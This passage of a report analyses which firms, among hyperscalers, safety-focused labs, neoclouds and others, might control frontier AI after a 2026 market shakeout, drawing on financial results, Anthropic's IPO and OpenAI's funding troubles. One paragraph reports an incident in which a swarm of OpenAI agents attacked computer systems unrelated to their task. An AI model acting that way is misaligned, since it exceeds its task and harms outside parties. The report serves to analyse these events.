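# Which Firms Would Control Frontier AI After a Market Shakeout

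## What a shakeout is, and where the AI industry stood in late 2026

A shakeout is a period in which many firms leave an industry and a few survivors take over the others' assets and customers. Carmaking went through one in the early twentieth century, and by the end of 2026 investors were debating whether artificial intelligence was heading for another. The debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies or company divisions that train these models are called frontier labs. They include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the part of Google that makes Gemini.

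Frontier AI labs need huge numbers of specialised chips, and some labs spend far more than they receive from customers. Investors and lenders cover the gap. If they stopped, some labs might fail, along with some of the companies that rent them computing power, and other firms would end up with their models, chips, staff and customers.

Which firms control frontier models after a shakeout affects safety as well as market competition. Whoever controls a model decides what tests it must pass before release, who may use it, how strongly to protect its weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy like any other file), and whether to halt a training run that looks dangerous. A failing lab may have promised to withhold any model that does badly on its safety tests, but a buyer that acquires the weights takes on that promise only if it chooses to or if a contract or law requires it.

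### Busts and shakeouts

A bust is a sharp fall in the funding and valuations of an industry that had been investing heavily. A bust and a shakeout can each happen without the other. The United States had more than two hundred carmakers before the First World War and only about ten by the Second, though car sales rose for much of that time. Most of the firms that left did so because a few rivals, especially Ford, had learned to build cars far more cheaply. Roughly the reverse happened to the large American internet companies in 2022. Meta's shares lost about three quarters of their value between their 2021 peak and autumn 2022, yet Meta and its main rivals all stayed in business and kept their users.

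The cause of a shakeout affects who ends up with the failed firms' assets. When a company fails in a healthy market, its rivals can borrow and bid against each other, so its assets tend to go to the firm that can use them best. In a bust, those rivals run short of money too. The seller may then face a fire sale, a forced sale at a price below what the assets would earn for their best user, and the assets go to whoever still has cash. Rich outsiders would probably gain more from an AI shakeout during a bust than from one that began because a single lab had pulled ahead technically.

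Failure can take several forms too. A lab could file for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure in which a company keeps operating while it restructures its debts or sells its assets. It could sell itself to a stronger company before reaching that point. Or it could stay in business but stop training frontier models, which would involve no court or buyer.

### What an heir would inherit

The most visible assets a failed lab leaves behind are chips, data centres, power contracts, model weights and training code. Labs do not own all of these. If a lab rents its computing power and stops paying, the chips stay with their owner or pass to the owner's lenders.

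A rival can gain market position, meaning customers, brand and distribution, without buying anything. Many businesses reach AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model, and they can often switch from one lab's API to another's with modest effort. To show how quickly the balance has moved, Igor Pejic, who writes on technology and finance, cites an estimate that Anthropic has 55% of business spending on model APIs, close to double OpenAI's share (*The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, 2026). The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Pejic also points out that API spending leaves out much of Google's business AI, which Google sells inside its office software and cloud service.

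Safety practice includes a lab's safety framework and its safety culture. The framework is the company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Safety culture is the shared habits by which an organisation notices, reports and acts on danger. A buyer could quickly adopt a failed lab's framework, but the culture depends on particular people, who can resign when the owner changes. In this report, a safety-committed lab is a frontier lab that has bound itself, by published rules or by its control structure, to limit development or release on safety grounds. Anthropic presents itself as such a lab, but whether it or any other firm deserves the label depends on its record.

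When a lab fails, its computing power, models, customers, staff and safety framework can easily be separated. Suppose a lab that rents all its chips runs out of money. Its cloud provider keeps the chips and perhaps holds a licence to the models. A competitor signs up most of the business customers within weeks. The safety researchers take jobs at four or five employers, and the safety framework stays online but nobody applies it. Several firms would then have gained from the failure, but none would have fully inherited the lab.

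### The candidates

Six groups could plausibly end up with some part of a failed lab.

| Candidate | Examples | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Pure-play labs, whose only large business is AI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Share sales and customer revenue; Anthropic sells shares on the stock market, OpenAI in private rounds |
| Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies | Microsoft, Google, Amazon; usually also Meta, though it sells little cloud service | Profits from older businesses such as advertising, software and retail |
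| SpaceX with xAI | SpaceX and its Grok models | Rocket launches, satellite internet and share sales |
| Neoclouds and their lenders | CoreWeave, Nebius | Debt, often with the chips as collateral |
| Nvidia | Nvidia | Sales of AI chips |
| Chinese and open-weight developers | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Parent companies' other businesses, founders and venture investors |

Neoclouds are newer companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. The table includes their lenders because a lender that seizes chips as collateral then owns them. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run, so if its developer failed, many people would still have copies and no single successor would control the model.

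The groups overlap. Google is a hyperscaler that also trains frontier models, whereas Microsoft and Amazon, as Pejic notes, work heavily with models that other companies make. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, became a candidate by owning xAI. It raised $75 billion in its stock market listing in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hyperscalers also raise outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google was planning, also in June, to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

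### The sell-off and Anthropic's listing

Technology shares fell after reaching a record in early October 2026. Dina (2026), in The Next Web's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, reported that the Nasdaq had dropped 2.9% on 30 October and stood 7.8% below its record close of 6 October. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had fallen 12% the day before. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, noted that the main US indexes were at seven-month lows by 19 November. Commentators blamed worry about the scale of AI spending, the prospect of tougher regulation after the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, and higher interest rates. Lenders had also grown warier of neoclouds.

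On 18 November, Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, at $83 a share. That was above its target range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) and IANS's *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) gave final totals of $93.5 billion for its public offering and $119.5 billion including a private placement. News reports of $81 billion or $107 billion were correct before the underwriting banks used their option to buy more shares. The public offering of 980 million shares first brought in $81.3 billion. Seven chip and cloud companies bought a further 313 million shares at the same price in the private placement, for $26.0 billion, which brought the total to $107.3 billion. The banks then bought another 147 million shares, worth $12.2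 billion. About $2 billion of the final total went to the company's co-founders, who sold some of their own shares, so Anthropic itself received roughly $117.6 billion before fees.

Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the seven buyers in the placement, so three of the candidates in the table above already own a stake in another candidate. Such a stake does not necessarily carry control rights, meaning powers to appoint directors, block decisions or use the company's technology.

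Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, well above the $965 billion of its previous funding round in May, though investors had earlier expected a figure closer to $2 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, fell to about $82 within a week, and had passed $110 by 1 December. Such a volatile price is a poor guide to the long run, but Anthropic keeps the cash it raised whatever happens to the shares.

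### Third-quarter results

Anthropic's figures come from the listing prospectus it had to file with the US securities regulator. Nolan (2026) reviewed the amended version for Fortune in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI is private, and outsiders know its results from material that it gave to investors and that journalists then obtained. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* is one of the first-hand accounts, and Dina (2026) collects the others in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

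| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue in the previous quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Operating loss, counting stock pay | $567 million | about $13.5 billion |

The adjusted margin excludes stock pay and, for Anthropic, a charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Reports of OpenAI's loss differ because the Wall Street Journal's figure of $10.9 billion also excludes stock pay. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, relays the Journal's figure of $2.6 billion for stock pay. Adding the two gives the $13.5 billion that the Financial Times reported. Anthropic's $567 million also includes stock pay, so the last row compares the two companies on the same basis.

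The two companies' revenue figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the true gap in revenue is less than $7 billion. Correcting for this does not change the gap in losses, because any partner's cut counted as revenue is also subtracted as a cost.

OpenAI's position was improving in some respects. Its revenue had nearly tripled in a year, and its adjusted loss fell to $1.09 per dollar of revenue, from $1.50 the quarter before. Its president, Greg Brockman, said business customers now supplied more than half of its revenue. But some of the growth came from steep price cuts, and the loss in dollars still rose.

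Anthropic, for its part, is less secure than the table suggests. It had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and slipped back into loss mainly because it was renting computing power on expensive short-term contracts. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. It has also committed itself to $895.4 billion of future spending, most of it on computing, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic can meet the first year's bill: it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the listing. The later years depend on growth that nobody can promise. (Its net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter looks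 alarming but is mostly an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, whose value had gone up.)

### OpenAI's unfinished funding round

In September OpenAI began asking investors for $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. As AI shares fell, some investors reduced their commitments, and by the end of October the company had cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion and the target to about $20 billion. It had received about $11 billion by 6 November, and people close to the deal expected the rest within weeks. The rest had not arrived by 1 December, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. One adviser to wealthy individuals told the paper that none of their clients wanted to take part (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*; Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors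 Balk*).

OpenAI's November financing is not a down round, which is a sale of new shares at a lower company valuation than the previous sale. Its last round, in March, raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026). The valuation has since risen by almost half, but the amount investors will put in has shrunk. The $11 billion paid in November roughly equals one quarter's adjusted operating loss, although an operating loss differs from cash spent and OpenAI also had the March money to draw on.

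Pejic thinks OpenAI is trapped. He argues that a listing would probably value it well below $1.25 trillion, because investors can now buy Anthropic instead, and would raise too little cash for it to keep up. He concludes that frontier AI has become a race between Anthropic and Google. That seems premature. OpenAI overtook no rival in 2026, but it grew as fast as Anthropic in the third quarter. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) quotes a Financial Times column that called it "too soon to say OpenAI has missed its window". OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and the price it gets then will be a much better test of Pejic's conclusion.

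By early December 2026 no frontier lab had failed. Share prices had fallen, and one investor told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble", but the industry had just produced the largest IPO on record and had not yet had a bust in the sense defined above. Investors had become more selective, which hurt OpenAI most. A bust was therefore still only a possibility, and there are three main views about who would control frontier AI after one. The first is that the hyperscalers would, because they can keep spending through a bust and already own much of the computing power that the labs rent. The second is that the safety-committed labs would come out ahead, because the trust they have earned from customers, staff and investors would win them business from weaker rivals. The third is that neither group would end up in control, because control would be split among lenders, chipmakers,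 governments and developers abroad.

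## The view that the hyperscalers would inherit

A company with income from outside AI can wait out an AI bust, and the hyperscalers have far more such income than the labs. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warned in November that a bust like those in the American railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators acted first. Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission under President Obama and writes for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, put it more bluntly in 2025, writing that "the house always wins". Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, has set out the economics behind a similar view.

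Proponents of this view don't welcome the prospect and write to persuade governments to prevent it. That gives them some reason to make it sound likely, but anyone can check their reasoning against company accounts. They argue that the hyperscalers' older businesses would keep bringing in cash during a bust, which matters because AI chips need replacing every few years and a company without steady cash falls behind. They add that the labs rent computing power from the hyperscalers, which also own parts of the labs, and that the hyperscalers control the cloud services and office software through which many businesses buy AI.

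### Cash from older businesses

Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta could survive a bust at the frontier, because of their "massive, continuous free cash flow". Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending, which for these companies goes mostly on data centres and chips.

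By the third quarter of 2026, three of the four hyperscalers had no free cash flow. Most of the spending figures in the table below come from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*. Microsoft's spending and the cash flow figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

| July to September 2026 | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Planned capital spending for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | about $220 billion |
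| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

The four companies' capital spending came to more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, and their combined free cash flow was about −$26 billion. That sum is rough because the companies do not all count leased equipment the same way. Over the previous twelve months, their combined free cash flow was still $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year before. Microsoft's result looks slightly better than it otherwise would because it leases more of its equipment than the others do, which keeps the cost out of free cash flow at first, and because it spent less than planned when some outside suppliers delivered data centre capacity late.

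Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, expected something like this. It fitted growth curves to the accounts of these four companies and Oracle, another large cloud provider, from 2023 to early 2026. Capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash from operations by about 23%, so spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. On those trends, Alphabet would have run out of free cash flow in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of that year. Both ran out sooner. One-off items, including a $5.2 billion European fine, contributed to Alphabet's shortfall, but its free cash flow would have been negative even without the fine.

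Borrowing fills a growing part of the gap. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, calculated that new debt equalled 32% of the five companies' capital spending in the year to mid-2026, up from 9% in the 2024 financial year. Their total debt was about $700 billion. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that they issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025, up from $40 billion in 2020. In June, Alphabet planned a share sale that grew to $84.75 billion, about half of it for general purposes such as AI spending. The five had also signed about $820 billion of lease commitments that do not yet appear as debts on their balance sheets.

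Four of the five companies can afford these large sums. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each have total debt of about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or less. Oracle is the exception, having borrowed heavily to build capacity for OpenAI. In July, S&P cut its credit rating to one step above junk.

The hyperscalers' position is therefore weaker than the one Kshirsagar described, though still much stronger than the labs'. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed wrote in Fortune (2026) in June that investors had taken comfort "until recently" from the fact that big technology companies' profits paid for much of the boom. S&P expects the large AI spenders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only around 2029. If a bust came in 2027, most of the hyperscalers would still depend on lenders.

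Shareholders might also force the hyperscalers to cut back. Alphabet's fall on 29 October was its largest one-day drop as a listed company. Amazon's shares fell nearly 7% at one point in after-hours trading following its results, while investors rewarded Microsoft, whose free cash flow was still healthy. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) described a widening financial divide among the big spenders, with some relying more on capital markets.

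Amazon's answer to its investors was "We can fund this plan". Even if that proved wrong, the hyperscalers have room to cut spending. On the table's figures, the four together could have balanced their cash for the quarter by spending about an eighth less, although Amazon alone would have needed to cut by more than two fifths. OpenAI would have had to halve its costs to cover its adjusted loss. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, so unhappy shareholders can sell their shares but cannot overrule him.

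The companies might be slow to retreat, because they have already promised much of the money. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, slightly more than Anthropic's $895 billion. Still, all five companies in Epoch AI's data were profitable, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would very probably survive a bust. They are less certain to have money to spare for buying a lab at the bottom of the market. They could pay with their own shares, but those would probably have fallen too.

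### The cost of new chips

A lab needs the latest chips to stay at the frontier. Kshirsagar thinks AI chips have a useful life of one to three years, because better ones keep arriving and heavy use wears them out. A newcomer who bought a failed company's old data centre cheaply would therefore get little of use, and only companies able to keep buying new chips could stay on what he calls the "GPU treadmill" (GPUs are the processors that do most AI work).

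FactSet's evidence points to a longer useful life for chips. Rental rates and second-hand prices were holding up for Nvidia chips released three to six years earlier, partly because computing power was scarce. A bust would end the scarcity, so those prices are a poor guide to what a bankrupt owner could get. Replacing equipment is expensive for the hyperscalers too. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 60% of their capital spending, up from 43% in 2022, and a growing share of that replaces old equipment. A hyperscaler that stopped buying for two years would keep its buildings and power connections, but by Kshirsagar's reasoning its computing fleet would age like any other company's.

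### Labs as tenants

Most frontier labs run on computers that someone else owns. In *From open internet to open intelligence* (Brookings, 2026), a January address to a European Parliament event, Wheeler said that three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capability. He argued that a company that becomes a gatekeeper to computing power "can determine whose models compete". AI Now made a similar point about neoclouds. CoreWeave disclosed in its 2025 listing documents that it had heavy debts and relied almost completely on big customers such as Microsoft, the same companies it was trying to compete with.

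Kshirsagar groups the industry into coalitions: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with DeepMind, the research lab it bought. He calls OpenAI and Anthropic "subordinate partners". In both partnerships, the hyperscaler earns cloud fees, profits when its shares in the lab rise in value, and can launch a competing product at any time.

The first two pairings have loosened a good deal. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, told a US Senate committee in 2026 that OpenAI's deals included $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave, as well as agreements with Google and several chipmakers. Anthropic rents from both Amazon and Google. A lab with several suppliers can play them off against each other, so "subordinate" is too strong a word. AI Now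 had already described a shift from exclusive deals to "mutual dependence". The labs still depend on the hyperscalers as a group, since even CoreWeave relies on them.

The hyperscalers also depend on the labs, which are some of their largest customers. FactSet found signs of this concentration across the group. Microsoft reported that it had $677 billion of contracted business still to deliver at the end of September. If most of OpenAI's $250 billion commitment remains in that figure, OpenAI accounts for around a third of it. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft might gain some chips and technology, but it would also lose a large part of its expected revenue.

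AI Now's claim that the house always wins does not quite cover the case where customers want less AI than the industry has built for. The institute reasoned that cloud companies gain when computing power is scarce, because they control the supply, and also when models become more efficient, because each AI service then costs less to deliver. A bust caused by weak demand would hurt the hyperscalers most, and Myers West came close to describing one in her later testimony. She warned that many of the deals rely on the future revenue of a handful of developers, and that if the revenue fails to appear, "the house of cards could come falling down". She also urged Congress to stop a bailout that she considered arguably already under way. With public money, the hyperscalers might survive even such a bust.

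### Would Microsoft and Amazon want to run a frontier lab?

Owning data centres does not make a company good at training models. Microsoft and Amazon rely on other companies' models, which raises some doubt about whether they could take over frontier development or would want to.

AI Now replied that Microsoft and Amazon were both preparing alternatives. Microsoft had set up its own AI division under Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, and Amazon had begun developing its own models. Under the terms in force in 2025, Microsoft also had access to OpenAI's intellectual property and a 20% share of its revenue. A company in that position has a strong motive to buy a lab that gets into trouble, if only to keep its own products working.

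Amazon could take an easier route. It sells models from many developers through a cloud service called Bedrock, where 王 reports that large customers' spending grew almost sevenfold in a year. If OpenAI failed, Amazon could sell more of Anthropic's models to OpenAI's former customers without having to train any itself. Amazon would then have inherited market position without deciding which models get trained, how thoroughly to test them or when to stop, and those decisions matter a great deal for safety.

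### The dispute over Google's chip leases

Google is in principle the best placed, because it trains its frontier models on TPUs, AI chips it designs itself. In July 2026 the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis argued that Google had squandered this advantage, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026). Google had agreed to lease Anthropic up to one million TPUs under a contract that gave Google no right to take them back. SemiAnalysis said this left Google short of chips for training its own models and called it a structural mistake.

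The firm ranked Google fifth, behind what it saw as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought Meta might overtake Google within six months. It also linked the shortage of computing power to departures from Google. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer (the design behind most modern language models), had gone to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had gone to Anthropic.

Investors saw it differently at the time. FactSet noted the same month that Alphabet was the only one of the five large cloud spenders to have beaten the S&P 500 over the past year, and attributed this partly to its new Gemini models and TPU deals. Google Cloud's revenue then doubled in the third quarter to $30.7 billion. TPU sales supplied some of the growth, and the operating margin was 36%. These results address the complaint about money but only partly address the one about research, since a company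 can have a profitable chip business and a weak lab. The July ranking was soon out of date, however. Google has since released its Gemini 4 models, and Pejic, writing after Anthropic's listing, counted Google as one of only two real contenders.

Google's lack of a recall right matters more than the ranking. Google cannot reclaim the chips it has leased to Anthropic, a rival, while Anthropic can pay for them, and after the November listing Anthropic can pay for some time. If Anthropic ran out of money, the chips would presumably return to Google. The lease therefore hurts Google if Anthropic survives the shakeout, but would help Google inherit from Anthropic if it failed.

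### Sales channels and who keeps the gains

A hyperscaler can also gain from a shakeout because it already has customers. Google can put Gemini into its search engine and office software, and Microsoft can sell its Copilot assistant to companies that already use its programs. AI Now pointed to the stock market's reaction in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors seem to have concluded that cheaper models would help companies that already had products and customers. The reaction is consistent with this advantage, but one day's trading is weak evidence.

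Control of distribution could also shape which other companies survive. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that whoever controls the infrastructure will decide whether large incumbents or new firms build the applications that run on AI models.

Kshirsagar's most original argument concerns profit. After the busts in railways, electricity and telecoms, a few owners ended up with the infrastructure, yet most of the benefit went to its users. He gives three reasons:

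- Railways charged by weight and distance, and power companies by the kilowatt-hour, so neither took a share of what the customer earned. Regulators eventually held their rates down as well.
- The owners could see how much their customers used but had little idea which of them had found something profitable to do with it.
- They had neither the skills nor, in many cases, the legal freedom to enter their customers' businesses. Railways did not take up farming on any scale.

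He thinks none of this restrains the hyperscalers. No regulator caps what they charge for AI. They can tell from traffic which applications are succeeding, and they already sell software that competes with their customers' products. He adds that a business using an AI model rents reasoning as well as computing power, so the supplier can take a larger share of the value. If he is right, the hyperscalers might earn enough to justify their spending and avoid a bust of their own.

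The points about visibility and competing products seem sound, but the one about pricing is weaker. AI companies charge by the token (a fragment of text), much as utilities charge by the kilowatt-hour, so the difference is that AI rates aren't regulated. They depend on competition, which was strong enough in 2026 for OpenAI to cut prices steeply. The hyperscalers could keep most of the gains only after a shakeout had removed much of that competition. Kshirsagar allows that open-weight models could also limit their power by giving businesses a cheaper alternative even if several labs closed.

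### Competition authorities

A hyperscaler that tried to buy OpenAI or Anthropic would attract attention from competition authorities. An article in Tech Policy Press calls on them to unwind the existing links between hyperscalers and labs before any crash. It treats a January 2025 staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition agencies, as a guide for bringing cases against those links. The concern is that deals exchanging cloud services for shares tie the most promising labs to the companies they might otherwise displace. The article also welcomes the Commission's reported scrutiny of Microsoft's AI and cloud business.

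Wheeler doubts that authorities will move in time. He and Bill Baer, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in September that slow enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets (Baer and Wheeler, 2026, *Too little, too late*). AI Now's *Tackle Corporate Concentration Across the Entire AI Stack* calls the current US regulatory environment permissive.

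Timing would probably favour the hyperscalers too. A lab that is weeks from running out of cash cannot wait a year for a merger ruling, and if an authority blocked the sale, the lab might close. A hyperscaler could also get much of the benefit without buying the lab, by taking back its own chips, hiring the lab's staff and signing up its customers. Governments could instead take over some of the assets themselves. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, proposes that Congress build a public cloud out of data centres left stranded by a crash.

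### What would have to be true

The hyperscalers could lose money in a bust and still take over from weaker firms, as long as they lost less than everyone else. They would control frontier models only if several other conditions also held.

- Their older businesses must hold up in the same downturn. Google's advertising revenue already fell short of expectations in the third quarter of 2026, and a general recession would hurt advertising and retail along with AI.
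- Lenders must go on trusting them after they have stopped trusting labs and neoclouds. Oracle's downgrade is a warning to any cloud company that relies too much on one lab.
- At least one frontier lab must actually run short of money. Anthropic has the money from its listing, so OpenAI is the likelier case, and if OpenAI failed alone Anthropic might take as many of its customers as Microsoft or Google did.
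- The hyperscalers' claims must give them the models and the people who build them, and not merely the return of their chips. That depends on the small print of their contracts with the labs, on what happens to those contracts in bankruptcy, and on whether researchers would stay.
- Strong operating companies must be the usual heirs after a bust. The railways are an awkward precedent for Wheeler here, because on Kshirsagar's account it was often financiers, J.P. Morgan above all, who reorganised and combined the bankrupt lines.

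## The view that safety-committed labs would come out ahead

A lab could also survive a shakeout on its own, and at the end of 2026 Anthropic looked most likely to do so. It led in sales to businesses, and its public listing made it better able to withstand a freeze in funding. Its executives say that a reputation for safety helped it reach that position. If they are right, a shakeout might leave more careful labs in control of frontier AI, because customers and researchers would leave careless labs first.

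Most of the people who make this case manage Anthropic or invest in it. Pejic, who has no obvious stake in the company, argues only that Anthropic will be one of the survivors, and offers no view on whether safety would help it survive.

### Anthropic's argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic adopting a responsible practice and becoming known for it. People with offers from several labs then choose Anthropic because of the practice, and Amodei asks each of them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested". *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) quotes a 2024 version, in which the rival "gets really sick of it" after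 the fifth time and sets up a team to do the same thing.

Amodei is mainly describing how a practice spreads to competitors that stay in business. He says he does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. But he adds that the mechanism works better for the leading company, so Anthropic's commercial success is part of the plan. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the company's aim as showing that "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially".

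The commercial half has gone well. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* gives these estimates of where businesses spend their money on model APIs:

| Share of business API spending | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American business decision-makers for the report in September, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Menlo's investment in Anthropic calls for some caution about the exact numbers, but Anthropic's revenue supports the same conclusion. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, counted more than 1,000 Anthropic customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year in June, and put businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at 80%.

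Pejic forecasts a race between Anthropic and Google because of their access to money. He argues that in frontier AI, cash turns fairly directly into better models, and that until November a bear market would have made both Anthropic and OpenAI fall behind. The listing gave Anthropic a way to raise public capital that OpenAI lacks. Pejic also thinks OpenAI was wrong to put consumers ahead of businesses.

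### Surviving, and surviving because of safety

That forecast doesn't depend on Anthropic being careful. Axios likewise credited Anthropic's lead in June largely to an early focus on business customers, and warned that the lead could be fleeting. By either account, a reckless company with the same strategy and listing would have done equally well.

People often merge the claim that a safety-committed lab will survive with the claim that it will survive because of its safety commitments. The difference matters most after the shakeout. If safety attracts customers, it will continue to do so, and even an owner who cared nothing for it would have a reason to keep the commitments. If the lab instead survived because of good products and good timing, the commitments will last only as long as the people in charge want them to, and those people will feel pressure to drop whatever slows them down.

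Some of Anthropic's history suggests that caution costs money. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". It may have helped indirectly, by leaving the consumer market to OpenAI and pushing Anthropic towards businesses, but any such benefit would have been luck.

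### What customers pay for

The usual argument for the stronger claim is that banks, hospitals and law firms check a supplier's governance before they buy. In an investor's profile of Anthropic, inter.capital says the company's legal structure and published safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare. This is a plausible account of how procurement departments choose, but inter.capital supports it with figures on coding, where it puts Claude's share of business work at 42% to 54%, against about 21% for OpenAI. Those figures are little evidence of why anyone chose Claude.

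Menlo's own explanation is that "money follows capability". Coding is the largest category of business AI application, at $34 billion a year, and in coding a customer can quickly see whether a model does the job. Businesses also pay a large premium for the strongest models. Open-weight models account for 19% of usage in Menlo's data but only 4% of spending.

Anthropic's slower third quarter fits this explanation. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, attributed the slowdown to a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals' (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Users disliked several versions of its Opus model, OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and Anthropic's Fable had data retention problems. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip. Anthropic's growth fell by two thirds, although its reputation for safety had not obviously changed between the spring and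 the autumn.

A safety failure at OpenAI provides a rough test of whether customers leave a lab after such a failure. In the summer of 2026, in what is known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The incident helped convince Amodei that the whole industry should slow down, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, published an investigation in late August. OpenAI's revenue for the quarter still rose by about half, slightly faster than Anthropic's. This suggests that customers did not punish OpenAI for the incident, but it doesn't show that they would overlook a worse one, because this one did little economic damage, big customers take months to switch suppliers, and OpenAI was cutting prices.

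One problem with this view is that "safety" covers different things. A bank will pay for a model that does not invent figures or leak client data, because the bank itself bears the loss. Withholding a model that could help someone build a biological weapon benefits the public, and no single customer has much reason to pay for it. Research on controlling models probably serves both purposes to some degree. Amodei (2026), the main advocate of the Race to the Top, allowed in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this research has some commercial benefits. But he expected competition to make it harder and harder to focus on the risk of AI escaping control, and concluded that "the only solution is legislation". Even in his November essay, he claims only that customers respond to responsible practices "sometimes", while he says the effect on recruits comes "almost without fail".

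### Hiring

The evidence on staff is better, though most of it comes from Amodei, who says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a particular practice. He is in a position to know, and the practice of sending recruits back to explain themselves would be odd if few of them had joined for such reasons.

Money is now the rival explanation for why people work at Anthropic. Fore reports that, at the listing price, the average stake among its 5,300 employees was worth more than $40 million, and an estimated 598 of them, excluding the founders, held more than $100 million each. *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (Mills, 2026) reported in August that Amodei was worried about people joining for the wrong reasons and that interviewers were asking candidates a direct question about money.

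Someone who joined Anthropic in 2021 or 2022 could not have counted on a fortune of this size, so safety probably mattered more as a motive early on. For someone choosing an employer in late 2026, both safety and money favor Anthropic, and an outsider cannot tell the two motives apart. A long fall in Anthropic's share price would help distinguish them, since people who came for the mission would have more reason to stay than people who came for the money.

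### The Pentagon's designation

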